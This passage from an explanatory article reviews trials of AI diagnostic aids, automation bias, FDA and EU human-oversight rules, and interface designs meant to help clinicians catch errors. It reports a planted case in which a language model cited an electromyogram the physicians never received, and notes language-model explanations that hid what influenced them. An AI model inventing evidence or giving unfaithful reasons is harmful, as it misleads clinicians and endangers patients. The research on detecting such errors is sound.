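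FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. So a program that suggests embolism in an emergency department would probably fail. A commentary in the National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many situations in health care.

The FDA is concerned partly about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to overlook something because the program didn't flag it.

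The European Union's AI Act also relies on human checking, but as one duty among several. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, must explain how accurate their systems are and where they may fail. They must also design them so that overseers can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

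### Why average accuracy is not enough

Reasons can make doctors more accurate overall without helping them catch mistakes. Suppose a program suggests a diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who rejects a suggestion goes back to their own diagnosis, which is right 60% of the time. These invented figures compare three versions of the program:

| What the program displays | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Mistakes rejected | Correct final diagnoses |
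|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the diagnosis | 60% | 60% | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| Reasons that sound convincing for any diagnosis | 90% | 90% | 2 of 20 | 78 |
| Reasons that expose mistakes | 90% | 30% | 14 of 20 | 85 |

The second row works out as

80 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 76.8 + 1.2 = 78.

Convincing reasons raise the number of correct diagnoses from 72 to 78, because the program is usually right and doctors accept more of its suggestions. But doctors also reject only two of its 20 mistakes, down from eight. A trial that reported only the number of correct diagnoses would make these reasons look like a success. To find out whether doctors notice errors, researchers need to examine the cases in which the program is wrong, and the surest way to have enough of these cases is to insert errors deliberately.

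### Honest explanations of a biased program

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. According to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, participants first worked through two vignettes alone as a baseline, then saw AI predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

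The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with the standard model and its explanations, but 11.3 points below it with the biased model. Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not make up for this loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations openly showed the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The language models' explanations, by contrast, left out the influence of a hint, so doctors could not have spotted it there. Most of the harm from the biased models remained even though doctors could see what the models were using, so a faithful explanation can still fail to prevent most of the harm.

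The result may not apply to written reasons. A highlighted patch of bone shows which part of the X-ray affected the model's prediction but not how, and a clinician might assume that the model had detected something subtle in the lung behind it. A written reason such as "Her bones are thin, so she probably has pneumonia" would be much easier to reject. The trial also did not test the kind of software that the exemption covers, because a program that analyses X-rays fails the FDA's first criterion.

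Other research on images has had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the program also highlighted what it had used. The prediction significantly improved their accuracy, but adding the highlighting did not significantly improve it further.

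### Planted errors in written advice

Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran the best test with text, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each disease, and the proposed next steps.

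| | Accurate advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in the reasoning score was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages understate the difference on the flawed cases because they include three cases with good advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, since (84.9 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 73.3. Participants did not have to use the program. About 70% of them in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

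*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The program instead recommended a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a usually fatal disease of the nerves. To support this, it cited an electromyogram, a recording of the electrical activity in muscles, that the physicians had never received.

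A physician with no special knowledge of AI could have caught this by looking for the electromyogram in the case. The drooping eyelids and antibodies also pointed clearly to the right answer. But the invented result made the argument seem stronger to a reader who did not check. The lower scores show that readers missed at least some of the planted errors.

Every physician had taken the course and had access to the program, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice is worse than none. Half of the recommendations in one group were also wrong, much more than a doctor would accept from a real product. Such frequent errors could have made the physicians more suspicious, so they might be more likely to miss the errors of a program that is rarely wrong.

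Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a program's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review suggests that the fluent prose of a language model could make automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

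Some cases mislead both doctors and programs, so not every shared mistake is automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this by running their program even when the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. When the program was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they saw its suggestions and 38.8% if they did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 points may be due to seeing the suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

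### Failing to recognise good advice

Doctors also lose accuracy if they dismiss a program when it is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 physicians GPT-4 and their usual resources, and another 25 only the usual resources. Everyone had an hour for up to six unpublished vignettes based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps.

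In the trial, physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it.

This gap may have arisen partly because some physicians never saw the answers that earned GPT-4 its high score. Goh and colleagues wrote and refined the prompt that GPT-4 received when it worked alone, whereas the physicians typed their own questions, and a fifth of those in the GPT-4 group had never used such a model. The gap therefore does not necessarily show that doctors cannot tell when a program is right, although it is often taken as evidence of that.

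Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this problem in *From Tool to Teammate* by customising GPT-4 so that physicians only had to paste in the case. They used the same vignettes and scoring, with seventy physicians. In one group, the program gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians answered alone, pasted in the case with their answers, and then received the program's opinion and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both.

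These results and those of two other trials look like this:

| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors without the program | Doctors with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, program first | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct disease among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% |

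The improvement in Everett and colleagues' trial is encouraging, but the 75% used for comparison comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the program's opinion, not from a separate control group. Those physicians had seen a demonstration of the procedure, so they probably knew they could revise their answers and may have put less effort into the first attempt. They had also used such models more often than the physicians in the 2024 trial.

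Even with this design, the program's help did not always improve physicians' answers. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the program's opinion, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in this group never asked the program a follow-up question, yet all 14 changed their answers. We can't tell from the scores whether the program's reasons persuaded them or they simply adopted its conclusion.

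Cusacovich and colleagues tested a program in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, a program analysed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons for them, and questions to ask. Accuracy was 12.3 points higher with the program, and consultations took 10.7% longer. But the cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors without the program could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the program.

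None of these trials used one of today's leading models. A more accurate program would give doctors good advice more often, but its rarer mistakes would be harder to anticipate. A doctor who has seen a program succeed a hundred times has little reason to check its next answer carefully.

### Evidence from real patients

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The trial took place in real care, where, unlike in a simulated case, doctors must do more than find the diagnosis and a wrong one can harm a patient. To test whether the specialists simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it. The classifier did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also showed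 no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's output directly. It counts against wholesale copying, but doctors would also have written indistinguishable notes if they had ignored the chatbot, or if they had accepted its suggestions whenever these were close to what they would have written anyway. The comparison does not show what a doctor did when the chatbot was wrong.

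### Linking each reason to the record

If doctors don't look for the missing electromyogram, a program could look for it on their behalf. The display might place each stated reason next to the passage that supports it. For the woman from the flight, it could look like this:

| Stated reason for suspecting embolism | Passage in the record |
|---|---|
| Long flight five days ago | "11 h flight on Sunday" |
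| Takes oestrogen | "oral HRT for 2 years" |
| Clot in a leg vein on ultrasound | No matching passage |

An empty cell is easier to notice than a false statement in a fluent paragraph. The design would have exposed the invented electromyogram unless the program had also invented a passage to support it. Software can catch an invented passage by searching the record for its exact words.

Links would not expose an unfaithful rationale that cites only real findings, because every link would lead to a real passage. They also would not show whether the findings justify the diagnosis. None of the trials described above measured the effect of such links separately.

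### Showing the evidence against a suggestion

A program can also list findings that do not fit its diagnosis. For the patient who hurt her chest lifting a suitcase, it could point out her normal heartbeat and tender ribs. The doctor could use these findings to check the suggested diagnosis of embolism, even if the program's stated reasons did not reflect how it reached that diagnosis.

But the same program usually has to generate the objections. If it missed the tender ribs, it will probably leave them out of the list too. A doctor who sees a list of weak objections may then conclude that the diagnosis has been seriously tested.

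Everett and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a program that criticised both its own diagnoses and the physician's. The physicians did well with it, but they also received a ready-made prompt, a ranked list of diagnoses and a summary of disagreements, so we can't tell how much the criticism contributed. The program failed to display the comparison in about 10% of the cases in which the physician went first. The researchers also didn't plant errors, so we don't know whether the criticism would have exposed any.

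### Asking for the clinician's view first

A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis should find it easier to notice when the program's answer is different. In a 2026 review summarised by Bihorac, Brode recommends that doctors form their own assessment before consulting AI and that developers build this step into their software. Researchers have tested this design directly, with disappointing results.

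In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing the program's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw it first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. We would expect this if the program was usually right and an early opinion is harder to resist. We can learn little from this result about what happens when the program is wrong.

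In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants also saw a program's classification of each recording. They were told that the program was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the program's, and could then change it.

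Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the program's suggestion scored 52% on their final answers, compared with 65% for the others. The program was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so the final answers of those who had answered first agreed with it 48% of the time. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the experiment.

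Participants' confidence declined sooner than their trust in the program. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the program. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the program had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The program gave no written reasons, so the experiment shows only that forming a view first is not enough alone. A real program would also be unlikely to fail so quickly or so completely.

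Another drawback of having the physician answer first is that the answer may influence the program if the program can read it. Everett and colleagues told their program to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's diagnoses. They then compared 58 of its responses with lists that physicians had written without its help. The program's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the program had received that physician's list, but in 3% when it had received only the case. Its agreement with a physician may therefore partly reflect what the physician told it, which would make it weaker support for the diagnosis than an independent second opinion.

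A simple remedy is for the software to record the doctor's view without passing it to the model, and to show the doctor's view and the model's only when both are complete. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of this kind before they buy a diagnostic tool, and watch what happens when the doctor and the program disagree.

### Warning the clinician how far to trust an answer

Another approach is to tell doctors when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, tested a two-part warning. According to a registry entry that Syfrah reproduces, physicians saw the model's general accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in the particular case. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, so the trial could measure whether the warning made physicians less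 likely to accept wrong advice, as well as how it affected overall accuracy.

A warning like this helps only if the confidence signal is right. If a model marks an invented electromyogram in green, the colour is worse than no colour at all. The heart-sound experiment also shows the risk of quoting a general accuracy figure, since participants kept trusting the program when its accuracy no longer matched that figure.

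### What the clinician already knows

All of these designs still require somebody to recognise a mistake. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German doctors training to be general practitioners. Nearly half used AI every day, most often to find diagnoses they had not thought of. They checked its answers against guidelines, followed up its sources or asked it to explain its answers, but many said that checking depended on what they already knew.

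This is a problem because doctors most want help with the cases they know least about. A doctor who has never heard of myasthenia gravis can discover that the electromyogram is missing, but will not know that the drooping eyelids matter. Several of the trainees used AI for reassurance when they had no senior colleague to ask, and three admitted that its answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Interviews with 17 volunteers cannot show how common this is.

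How students use AI may affect whether they acquire that knowledge. Bihorac describes a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues in which some Chinese medical students could ask a program for answers, while others used one that only prompted them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew the programs, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. The correct diagnosis was given by 24.6% of those who had started with only the reasoning prompts, 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start, and 9% of those who had worked without AI. A single case is weak evidence, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. Still, the result suggests that a program can teach students to reason through a case if it makes them do so themselves.

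### Who else could catch the mistakes?

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, because they can monitor a program's results across thousands of patients. A doctor who sees three wrong suggestions in a month may put them down to bad luck, but a hospital that counts the wrong suggestions seen by all its doctors can see that the program has deteriorated.

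Some American health care providers want to go further and make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. They are lobbying the FDA for this, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices in August and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year.

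The providers' argument is good when a fault affects many patients, such as bias or a gradual decline in the model's performance. But a developer who monitors averages will not notice one invented electromyogram in one woman's case. A person or another program has to check that claim against her record before a doctor acts on it.
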